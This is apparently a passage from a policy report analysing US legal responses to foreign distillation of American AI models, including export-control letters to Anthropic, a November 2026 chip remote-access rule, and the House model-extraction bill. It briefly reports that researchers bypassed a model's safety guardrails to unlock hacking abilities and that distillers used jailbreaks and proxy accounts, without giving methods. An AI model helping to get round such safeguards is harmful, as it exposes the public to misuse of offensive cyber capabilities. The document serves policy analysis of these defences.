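IEEPA has its own difficulties. The existing emergency concerns malicious cyber activity, which the draft defined as unlawful attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning might qualify as an attack on confidentiality. Collecting millions of ordinary answers through a false account fits that definition less well, so a president would have a stronger legal basis after declaring a new emergency or broadening the existing one. IEEPA also exempts the export of information and informational materials, such as books and films, and a provider might argue that this exemption covers a model's answers. That argument seems stronger against a ban on service than against a duty to report the customer's identity.

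Allison and Triolo noted legal scholars' concern that presidents were overusing IEEPA and that a successful court challenge could also weaken the sanctions system. The emergency has nonetheless lasted, and Biden issued another cybersecurity order under it in January 2025, nearly ten years after Obama declared it (White House, *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation*, 2025).

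The Defense Production Act requires neither an emergency nor a foreign party, and it would fit an aggregate report better. BIS could ask a handful of developers how much of their API use came from foreign-owned customers, and could present the request as a survey of an industry important to defence. BIS would find it harder to justify demanding the names and owners of thousands of small foreign businesses as part of a survey of American industry. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so it is an uncertain basis for a permanent duty.

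Export-control law is another possible basis for BIS, and Congress could avoid most of these questions by creating the duty itself. The January draft would supply much of the text either way, but it would need a rewritten definition of a covered service and would have to add the customer's parent company to the list of required information.

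## The export-control orders of June and November 2026

American export controls apply mainly to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. An API customer ordinarily receives none of these, because the model stays on the provider's servers and the customer gets only its answers. BIS's power to restrict or identify API customers under export law therefore depends on whether letting a foreigner query a model is an export. BIS guidance dating back to 2009 suggested that it was not. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took the opposite view of two Anthropic models, and in November BIS restricted foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips.

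### BIS's earlier guidance on remote access

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning technical information needed to develop, produce or use something. An export occurs when any of these leaves the United States, or when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreigner. If a company in Boston shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its office, BIS treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

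Cloud computing didn't seem to fit either description. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. A Mayer Brown article on Mondaq cites three advisory opinions to the same effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies widely rely on these opinions, and BIS still has them on its website.

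An ordinary API sale falls well within this guidance, because the customer never receives the model's parameters or code. A model's answer could contain controlled technical information, and sending that answer abroad might be an export even under the older view. But the control would apply to that answer, not to the customer's access to the model.

### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which requires one company to get a licence for transactions the general rules might allow. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to export Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

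According to public reports summarised in the Mondaq article, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails. The workaround gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Commerce was therefore worried about misuse of the models, not copying. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for the government and developers to work together on releasing frontier models.

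Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it disabled both models for all users, including Americans. On 26 June, Lutnick's second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not exempt anyone for Fable 5, which returned to service on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

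Also on 26 June, according to the Mondaq article, another developer announced that the government had asked it to begin with a limited release of its new models. Only a few trusted partners would have access at first, and the developer had told the government who they were. This list resembles a customer-level report, but it is a poor way to find distillers because the developer chose the customers itself and included those it had most reason to trust.

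### Commerce's claim of authority

Commerce cited two legal grounds in the June letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was an EAR provision that lets BIS require a licence when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

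Both grounds require the model to be something export law covers. Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq notes that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce's letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and was almost certainly not written with AI models in mind.

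Even if a model is controlled technology, Commerce has to show that an API customer receives it. The letter treated remote access as a "release", contrary to the three advisory opinions. Commerce could reply that those opinions only apply the rules to particular facts and that it may change its interpretation. But BIS had urged Congress to pass a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS doubted it already had that power, though it doesn't prove that BIS lacked it, since a bill can clarify existing law.

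The directive's geographic scope is another weakness. Models that can find and exploit software flaws would interest foreign intelligence services, so Commerce had a factual basis for its concern about China and Russia. But a rule about particular countries does not obviously support a licence requirement for a Canadian accountant. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Fable's return may have left the court with less to decide.

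If BIS applied the letter's reasoning generally, any company selling AI services to foreigners might need licences. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the government was responding to the hacking abilities of particular models. BIS could make that narrower policy explicit by publishing technical thresholds and placing the models in the EAR's temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

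The letter is a weak legal precedent for origin reporting, but it is important in practice. Anthropic shut the models down without waiting for a court to decide whether Commerce had the power to require a licence. A provider in that position has little choice, because it could face penalties if it keeps serving customers while disputing the order and then loses.

### Nationality, location and ownership

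The June letter used the EAR's "foreign person" test, which differs from both geographic origin and ownership. An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or someone with protected status, such as a refugee. A Canadian in Boston on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but a Chinese citizen with a green card is not. A company is foreign if it is organised under foreign law, so a Delaware company is not a foreign person even if its parent is in Beijing. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft for cloud companies, by contrast, would have counted anyone located in the United States as a US person.

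The table below applies the letter's test to four users, assuming that Commerce used the EAR's definition and that access counts as an export. It compares the results with those from a provider's block on users in China and from the company test in the November chip rule.

| User | June letter | Block on users in China | November company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa at an American-owned firm in Boston | Licence needed | Allowed | Not restricted |
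| American at the same firm, working from Shanghai | Licence probably needed, because the access is abroad | Blocked | Not restricted |
| Singapore company with a Beijing parent | Licence needed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Delaware company with a Beijing parent and only American staff in the US | No licence needed | Allowed | Restricted |

Anthropic already had the tools to deal with much of the letter's scope. It limits its API by location, so it could presumably have shut off most users outside the United States the same way, though not those who hid their location. Finding the foreign persons inside the country was harder. A business customer may give one API key to hundreds of employees, or build it into a product with thousands of users, and Anthropic sees the key's requests without knowing who typed them. Even under its August 2026 verification policy, Anthropic asked for photo ID from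 only one representative, and many identity documents don't show nationality.

The shutdown is thus good evidence that Anthropic lacked reliable data on its users' nationality, but weak evidence of how much it knew about their location or owners. Anthropic's claim also covered only what it could do at short notice. Given a few months, it might have asked business customers to certify that only US persons would use the models, as some defence contractors already do with their own staff. A company facing penalties for every mistake also has reason to close a service entirely, even if it could identify most of the people it had to exclude.

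Origin reporting would not have prevented the shutdown. Even with perfect records of its customers' locations and owners, a provider would not have known which employees of a Boston law firm were Canadian. The second letter avoided this problem by approving whole organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Anthropic could then check whether a customer was on a list, which API providers can do reliably with direct customers.

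### The November rule on remote access to chips

The November rule returned to a test based on ownership. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company receiving the chips is located elsewhere. BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026 guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The same test applies to Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, which lists places under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

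Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. BIS had tried to limit such use in some earlier licences. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required, as one condition for certain chip exports to China, that the buyer screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties.

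The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies even though the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees that unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The administration has officially replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so the rule covers ordinary AI systems as well as hypothetical ones.

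Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips, servers containing them and related technology to a data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. TPP (total processing performance) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips, so 12 million equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

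TPP measures how fast the hardware is, not how long a customer uses it, so a small cluster stays below the November rule's threshold however long it runs. Egan and Heim had proposed a threshold for cloud customers based on total computation, which a small cluster could reach by running for long enough. Splitting a large cluster between buildings doesn't avoid the November threshold, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources and work as one. WilmerHale considers the threshold low because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip-licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence in a low-volume order.

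The rule can also apply to chips that were already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rented them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia. The operator would then need a licence, even if another company had imported the chips or the operator was headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already served restricted companies at this scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue. BIS will review applications case by case.

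BIS has a stronger legal argument here than Commerce had in June, because advanced chips are undoubtedly subject to the EAR and BIS has long controlled how buyers use them. But a customer who logs in from abroad doesn't receive the chip, and BIS previously advised that the service was outside its rules. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the new rule.

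BIS also maintains that its existing chip controls cover some of this activity. In its view, exporting chips "for an entity" in China includes exporting them to a data centre where Chinese companies are the only remote users or take more than half of the computing power. It has advised companies that broke the controls in this way to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* is more openly sceptical, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service and many companies in the region had assumed that such sales were legal.

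### Which customers the rule makes suppliers investigate

Under the rule's company test, Alibaba's Singapore affiliate would count as restricted, but a Singapore start-up owned directly by two Beijing residents probably would not, because it has no parent company.

Exporters might still identify the start-up, because BIS requires them to investigate more than the company test covers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter must obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks to show whether any of the centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by "persons located in" a listed country. The passage the firm quotes includes individuals and sets no minimum shareholding, so an exporter might have to record the start-up's owners even if no licence is necessary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License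 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled by people in listed countries. BIS's own summary is the safer guide, and it mentions only headquarters and parent companies.

BIS also expects suppliers to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions this raises, including who ultimately benefits from the computing power and whether an intermediary is renting it on a restricted company's behalf. BIS's explanation, as Holland & Knight quote it, also extends the requirement to a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". So a Chinese developer could not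 avoid the rule just by having a Singapore contractor rent the chips.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. If it goes ahead without doing so, BIS will presume that it knew about the restricted use. The EAR's definition of knowledge already includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by declining to ask. An exporter that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that changing to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

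BIS's presumption would be a useful model for origin reporting. An OpenAI customer with something to hide can refuse verification and keep the access it already has. Under a similar presumption, a provider would have to treat a large customer that refused to name its owners as restricted. This would do little about a company that gives a false name, however, since the provider might have no reason to doubt it.

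### Records and reports

Most of the ownership information from these checks will stay with data centres and exporters. The data centre checks its customers, and the exporter obtains and keeps evidence of the checks. BIS can examine that evidence when it reviews a licence application or investigates a shipment, but the rule does not generally require data centres to send BIS a list of their remote customers. This is closer to the recordkeeping in the 2024 cloud draft than to customer-level reporting.

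The rule does require monthly reports on some chip sales. It adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Suppliers who use the exclusion must report the previous month's transactions by the first business day of each month. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, each report identifies:

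- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification, its TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

These reports include a field for the ultimate parent, which the 2024 draft and the providers' published verification forms lack, but they cover buyers of chips. If a supplier ships 1,000 chips to an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore, and the cloud company rents half of them to a subsidiary of Tencent, the supplier's report would name the cloud company and its American parent. It would probably not name the subsidiary, which never receives the chips, although the separate data centre rule would require the supplier to ask about such customers.

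The data centre rule includes one small reporting duty that concerns remote use by restricted companies. The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media, but a company relying on this exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. A supplier might have to tell BIS, for example, that a Chinese retailer uses American chips to recommend products. If an arrangement needs a licence, BIS would learn of the use from the licence application, if the supplier or operator filed one.

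### Whether the rule covers API sales

BIS described the control as applying to data centres that provide restricted companies with "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". An API customer uses computing power indirectly, because the provider runs a model on its chips to answer each request. BIS also said the control was meant to prevent the use of this computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so its concern extended beyond training. The exemption for recommender systems also suggests this, because those systems do much of their work after training, and BIS would have had less need to exempt them if the rule ignored the running of finished models.

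None of this clearly treats selling a model's answers as selling computing power. A company that rents chips can choose what to run on them, including its own training, while an API customer can only send requests to the provider's model. BIS's phrase "providing SI models to a D:5 company" is the closest wording to an API sale, but it could mean handing over a finished model that the company can run itself. Jones Day summarises this part of the rule as covering remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies, which leaves the same uncertainty. The narrower reading, which excludes API sales, seems more natural in a rule about chips, but the wording is loose enough that BIS could adopt the wider one.

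The wider reading could affect a company like OpenAI, which sells to some Chinese-owned firms in Singapore. Suppose it rented chips in a Malaysian data centre to run its API for Asian customers. The company exporting new chips to that data centre would have to ask who used them, and might also need to know how much of the API traffic came from restricted companies. OpenAI could work that out only by checking who owned its customers. It would then pass information about them to the data centre, which would pass it on to the chip exporter. All three are private companies, and the government would not necessarily receive the information.

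Even on this reading, a provider could serve the same customers from the United States. The licence requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to apply to chips already in an American data centre that stay there. A customer in Singapore whose requests went to Virginia might get slightly slower responses, but the answers would be the same.

The threshold would also miss distillation on the scale disclosed so far. If, for illustration, each H100 can process 1,000 tokens a second for a large model, 750 of them could process about 65 billion tokens a day. They could process Lambert's highest estimate for the February campaigns against Claude, 400 billion tokens, in about six days. Spread evenly over two months, that traffic would have used about a tenth of the threshold capacity. Other restricted companies' use of the same data centre would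 also count towards the threshold, but a distiller with false accounts would not appear among those companies.

The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on the export of model parameters. BIS could still require a licence by letter for a particular model if that model is subject to the EAR. The rule gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters, but only about chips and related items destined for restricted data centres. It therefore does not settle the legal question Commerce raised in June about API access to the model itself.

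### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Its supporters in Congress want to stop foreign adversaries from using cloud services to access technologies they cannot buy, including AI chips. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

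The bill would give BIS most of the authority over chips that critics think it lacks. BIS could regulate the rental of computing power directly, without having to treat serving a new remote customer as a transfer of the hardware. Its authority over a data centre in Malaysia run by a Malaysian company would still depend on that company's use of American technology, as it does under the November rule.

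API access to models is a harder case, because the bill covers remote access to "items subject to the EAR". A customer who sends requests to Claude uses both a model and the chips that run it. If the model isn't an item subject to the EAR, BIS would have to argue that buying answers amounts to remote access to the chips. Congress could remove the doubt by naming AI models and API access in the bill, or BIS could publish a control on specified models and defend it as a control on technology.

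The government would not learn who a provider's customers were from either step alone. BIS would still have to write a rule setting out which customers to check, what counts as a restricted owner and what to report. Export law would suit a triggered report fairly well, since BIS could require a licence to serve restricted companies and make providers report customers whose owners they could not establish. It would suit reporting every customer less well, because most would need no licence. IEEPA, the emergency law behind the 2024 cloud draft, already lets the president demand records of dealings with foreign parties, whether or not an API request is an export.

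## The White House memorandum and the House bill on model extraction

In April 2026, two months before Commerce's first letter to Anthropic, the White House and the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a response to distillation in which AI companies would voluntarily share signs of abuse and the government would name and punish the firms responsible. This is the main alternative to origin reporting, and it does not rely on reports about customers. Companies had already begun sharing by April, but the government has mostly threatened punishment rather than imposed it.

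### The memorandum and what followed

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Asia Times reported that the memorandum described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

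According to IAPS's summary, the memorandum commits the administration to telling companies about attackers and their tactics, developing best practices for defence, and exploring ways to hold attackers accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the administration also promised to promote wider information sharing among developers. None of these commitments requires a company to hand over customer records.

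The agencies' advisory of September 2026 made some progress on the first two commitments by describing the distillers' methods and recommending defences. Progress on accountability has been slower. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distillation and switched rapidly between ways of accessing the model. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government would consider imposing sanctions on foreign companies that stole intellectual property and adding them to the Entity List.

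Some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. The dates support their doubt. Fable appeared in June, Anthropic disabled it from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Fable was available for about a month at most before then. That may be long enough to collect data for the last stages of training, but leaves little time to build most of a model's abilities.

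In an opinion article of 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urged the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which suggests that it had not done so by then. Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One was Megaspeed, a data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

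### What counts as an attack, and who counts as an attacker

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would turn much of this approach into law. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The committee transferred the State Department's role in the original text to the Commerce Department. The latest available text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 16 June, when Huizenga tried to attach the bill to larger legislation. It keeps the original definitions and most of the wording.

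A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

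The model's owner must be a US person that keeps the parameters private and controls access through its terms and an interface such as an API. Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download, would therefore not count.

Officials could conclude that someone was using an account for distillation without knowing who owned it. They could infer this from the volume and timing of the queries, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence against MiniMax.

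Ownership matters more in the definition of an "entity of concern". The term covers foreign persons and companies located or headquartered in a country of concern, those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, and those under the direction or control of such a company. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, and any other country under a US arms embargo that the Commerce Secretary designates. Alibaba's Singapore affiliate would qualify because of its parent, though being an entity of concern carries no penalty by itself. A Delaware company with a Beijing parent would probably not qualify, because the definition is limited to foreign persons.

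The definition also covers any foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction attack, wherever they are. This part of the definition doesn't require a link to a country of concern, although CNAS describes an entity of concern as having one. If a professor in Zurich trained a small model on Claude's answers when her contract specifically forbade it, she would arguably have committed a model extraction attack and become an entity of concern, even if she had used her real name and paid full price.

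The third definition targets resellers. A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts through which entities of concern reach models that location restrictions in the owner's terms would otherwise bar them from using. Since any foreign person located in China is an entity of concern, a "transfer station" that sold Claude only to students in Shanghai would fit, even if none of them distilled anything. A service that sold accounts to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore is a harder case, because Anthropic bars that customer for its ownership and the bill mentions only location restrictions. The definition would not cover an American reseller.

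Under an exception, an entity does not become a fraudulent account network provider solely because it "creates or transmits location information" so that people in a country of concern can use the internet for free expression. The exception would protect a company whose virtual private network helps a dissident read foreign news through a server in Tokyo, unless the company also sold Claude accounts.

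### From assessment to sanctions

The June text sets these steps and deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess who has carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts | Commerce, with other agencies | 180 days |
| Report the findings to Congress | Commerce | 210 days, then yearly updates for three years |
| Publish best practices for detection, prevention and response | Commerce | 210 days |
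| Vote on adding entities to the Entity List | The agencies' End-User Review Committee | 210 days |
| Set up a channel for companies to share information | Commerce | None stated |
| Publish a list of attackers | Commerce | None stated |
| Block attackers' and account suppliers' property | The president | At the president's discretion |

The assessment would have to identify the countries the attacks came from and, where possible, count the attacks attempted in the previous two years and locate the account suppliers' offices and data centres. Much of the evidence is in providers' records. Commerce would have to consult model owners that distillers had targeted, but the owners' participation "shall be voluntary". The permanent channel for sharing information with Commerce would be confidential and also voluntary. A company could therefore decline to discuss a campaign, and the assessment would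 lack its evidence.

The public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name individuals and entities that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Commerce could not publish a model owner's confidential information without permission. An account supplier would appear on the list only if it had also conducted or directed an attack, although the president could sanction it either way.

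The provision for an Entity List vote has a drafting problem. Read literally, it requires a vote only on entities identified in the routine assessments that follow the first one, not on companies named in the first. If Commerce took the full 180 days over the first assessment, the committee would have 30 days to vote on entities identified later. It could still add companies from the first assessment under its existing powers. The committee would also consider affiliates in which a listed entity owned at least half, directly or indirectly, but the bill doesn't require providers to collect the ownership information needed to find them.

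### Whether any version requires customer reports

Neither the bill as introduced nor the June text's provisions on the assessment, information sharing and the Entity List require companies to report customers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) offers some independent confirmation for the committee's version. It had to identify any new mandate on private companies and found only one, which arises from sanctions. Companies that must already monitor and report foreign transactions, and block sanctioned parties' assets, would have to check for a few more names. A provider might then have to report dealings with Moonshot, but only if the government had already sanctioned Moonshot and the provider recognised it as the customer.

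The budget office expected the bill to affect very few people and companies. It estimated the government's costs at $35 million from 2026 to 2031, including the equivalent of five full-time staff to run the information-sharing platforms and prepare reports. That is enough staff to handle occasional tips from a handful of developers, but too few to examine a register of every foreign API customer.

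The bill appears not to have become law by December 2026. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it on 30 June, and Hansen was still calling for its passage in mid-November. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a push to add four chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, but H.R. 8283 was not one of them. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the idea could survive the change of control, though perhaps with different wording.

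A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, also relies on voluntary action. The bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Sharing among competitors

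OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect adversarial distillation shortly before the House bill appeared, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety and security work, and only members receive it. CNAS noted that Elon Musk's xAI was not a member as of June, although the agencies later listed its Grok models among the distillers' targets.

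CNAS proposes a shared database of hashed signals. A hash is a short string computed from data such as a prompt or an account detail. The same input always produces the same hash, but nobody can simply work backwards from the hash to the input. By uploading hashes, OpenAI and Google could learn that they had both received the same prompt without showing each other its text. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove it.

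Prompts are harder to match than copies of a video. With an ordinary hash, changing one character produces an unrelated result, so a distiller who varied each prompt slightly would avoid a match. CNAS mentions "similar or matching" hashes, which implies a method that gives similar prompts similar hashes, but such a method also reveals more about the prompt. Exact hashes would work better for payment cards and IP addresses that recur across providers. But they would protect IP addresses poorly, because the older format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer can hash them all and look for the match.

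Antitrust law makes companies cautious about this kind of cooperation because competitors could use shared customer information to divide up the market or agree on whom to refuse. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the forum's work and NSTM-4 as coordinated action by American industry and government, driven by unease over China's progress with open models. Companies that share only evidence of fraud have an answer to any charge of collusion. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, because the information was technical and limited and did not cover matters such as prices.

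The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from antitrust liability when they shared cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. That law was due to expire at the end of September 2026, and its status in December is unclear, so a company would have to confirm that Congress had renewed it before relying on the exemption. Even if the law is in force, it fits distillation poorly because, as CNAS points out, these campaigns abuse a commercial service and need no malware or network intrusion.

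CNAS therefore asks the two antitrust agencies for new guidance, based on the reasoning of 2014, that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. It also wants guidance on the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that limits what providers may disclose. The protection would not cover personal information about legitimate users or commercially sensitive information unrelated to the threat. These limits are sensible, but they would exclude most origin data. For example, OpenAI could warn Google about an IP address used by a suspected distiller, but it could not safely send a list of its Singapore customers and their parent companies, because Google would like to sell to the same businesses.

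### Naming and punishing distillers

CNAS wants the president to declare a new national emergency over distillation under IEEPA. An order could then bar American companies from selling computing infrastructure or inference to named foreign firms, or block the firms' property. CNAS proposes first blocking the intermediaries' property and barring service to the Chinese developers, then blocking the developers' property only if they continued. The House China committee also wanted Commerce to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List and cases referred to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, The Straits Times reported.

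An Entity List designation might not stop API sales, a gap that CNAS expects the Remote Access Security Act to fill. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), but the Senate has not yet passed it. CNAS is inconsistent about whether IEEPA has the same gap. It first claims that an IEEPA order would give immediate authority to prohibit inference sales, then that designations under IEEPA could not fully prohibit them without the new act. The first claim is more convincing, because IEEPA doesn't require an export.

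A ban on serving Moonshot would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses to serve it. Moonshot allegedly gained access through accounts under other names, and Anthropic can't apply a sanctions list to a customer it hasn't recognised. Sanctions would have to work mainly by deterring Moonshot with the threat of losing banks, investors and suppliers. In Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the outlet's technology editor argues that software can't be stopped at a border and that American companies should strengthen their own defences. Stronger defences help with detection, but a distiller that loses nothing when caught can keep trying.

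### Objections to the bill

IAPS supports the bill but thinks it leaves out too much. The bill doesn't address the antitrust and privacy questions that may stop companies from cooperating. It doesn't expressly let Commerce share what it learns with other agencies, even though officials deciding on sanctions would need that information. It also leaves federal agencies free to use models built through extraction attacks, and it doesn't classify these attacks as trade secret theft, which would help make sanctions available under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. IAPS wants the government to study the legal barriers to sharing and update its report to Congress at least once a year for five years. The June text still stops the updates after three years and adds no power for agencies to share information with each other.

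In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Maldonado worries that the bill covers too much. She argues that federal sanctions should not depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing, and asks the government to explain how its own development of military AI fits the rules.

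Her definition would spare the professor in Zurich, but it might also spare a large distiller with a genuine account. If Alibaba's Singapore affiliate signed up with OpenAI under its own name and used the account to train Qwen, it would have broken OpenAI's terms without committing account fraud. A better amendment might keep the terms-of-use condition but apply it only above a substantial volume, with an exemption for published research.

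Maldonado also objects that the public list would probably rest on AI companies' own disclosures, which nobody has independently verified. This concern is serious because the companies supplying the evidence compete with those they accuse. She proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name.

### What a mandatory origin report would add

For known campaigns, a duty to report suspected distillers would mostly duplicate what developers already do. OpenAI told the government about the Alibaba-linked users it suspended in June, and Anthropic took its accusations against Alibaba to Congress. Both companies had commercial reasons to do so. A duty triggered by suspicion could even do harm by giving companies a reason to look less carefully, since they would then have less to report.

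Cloud companies and routing services have weaker reasons to share information voluntarily, so a duty to report would add more in their case. The bill's sharing channel is open to "owners" of closed-source models, meaning US persons with enough legal or contractual rights to control access to a model or a deployment of it. AWS might qualify because it runs Claude under an agreement with Anthropic. OpenRouter probably would not, because it only forwards requests. It could take part in the consultation, but it would not be guaranteed a place in the permanent channel or be required to use it.

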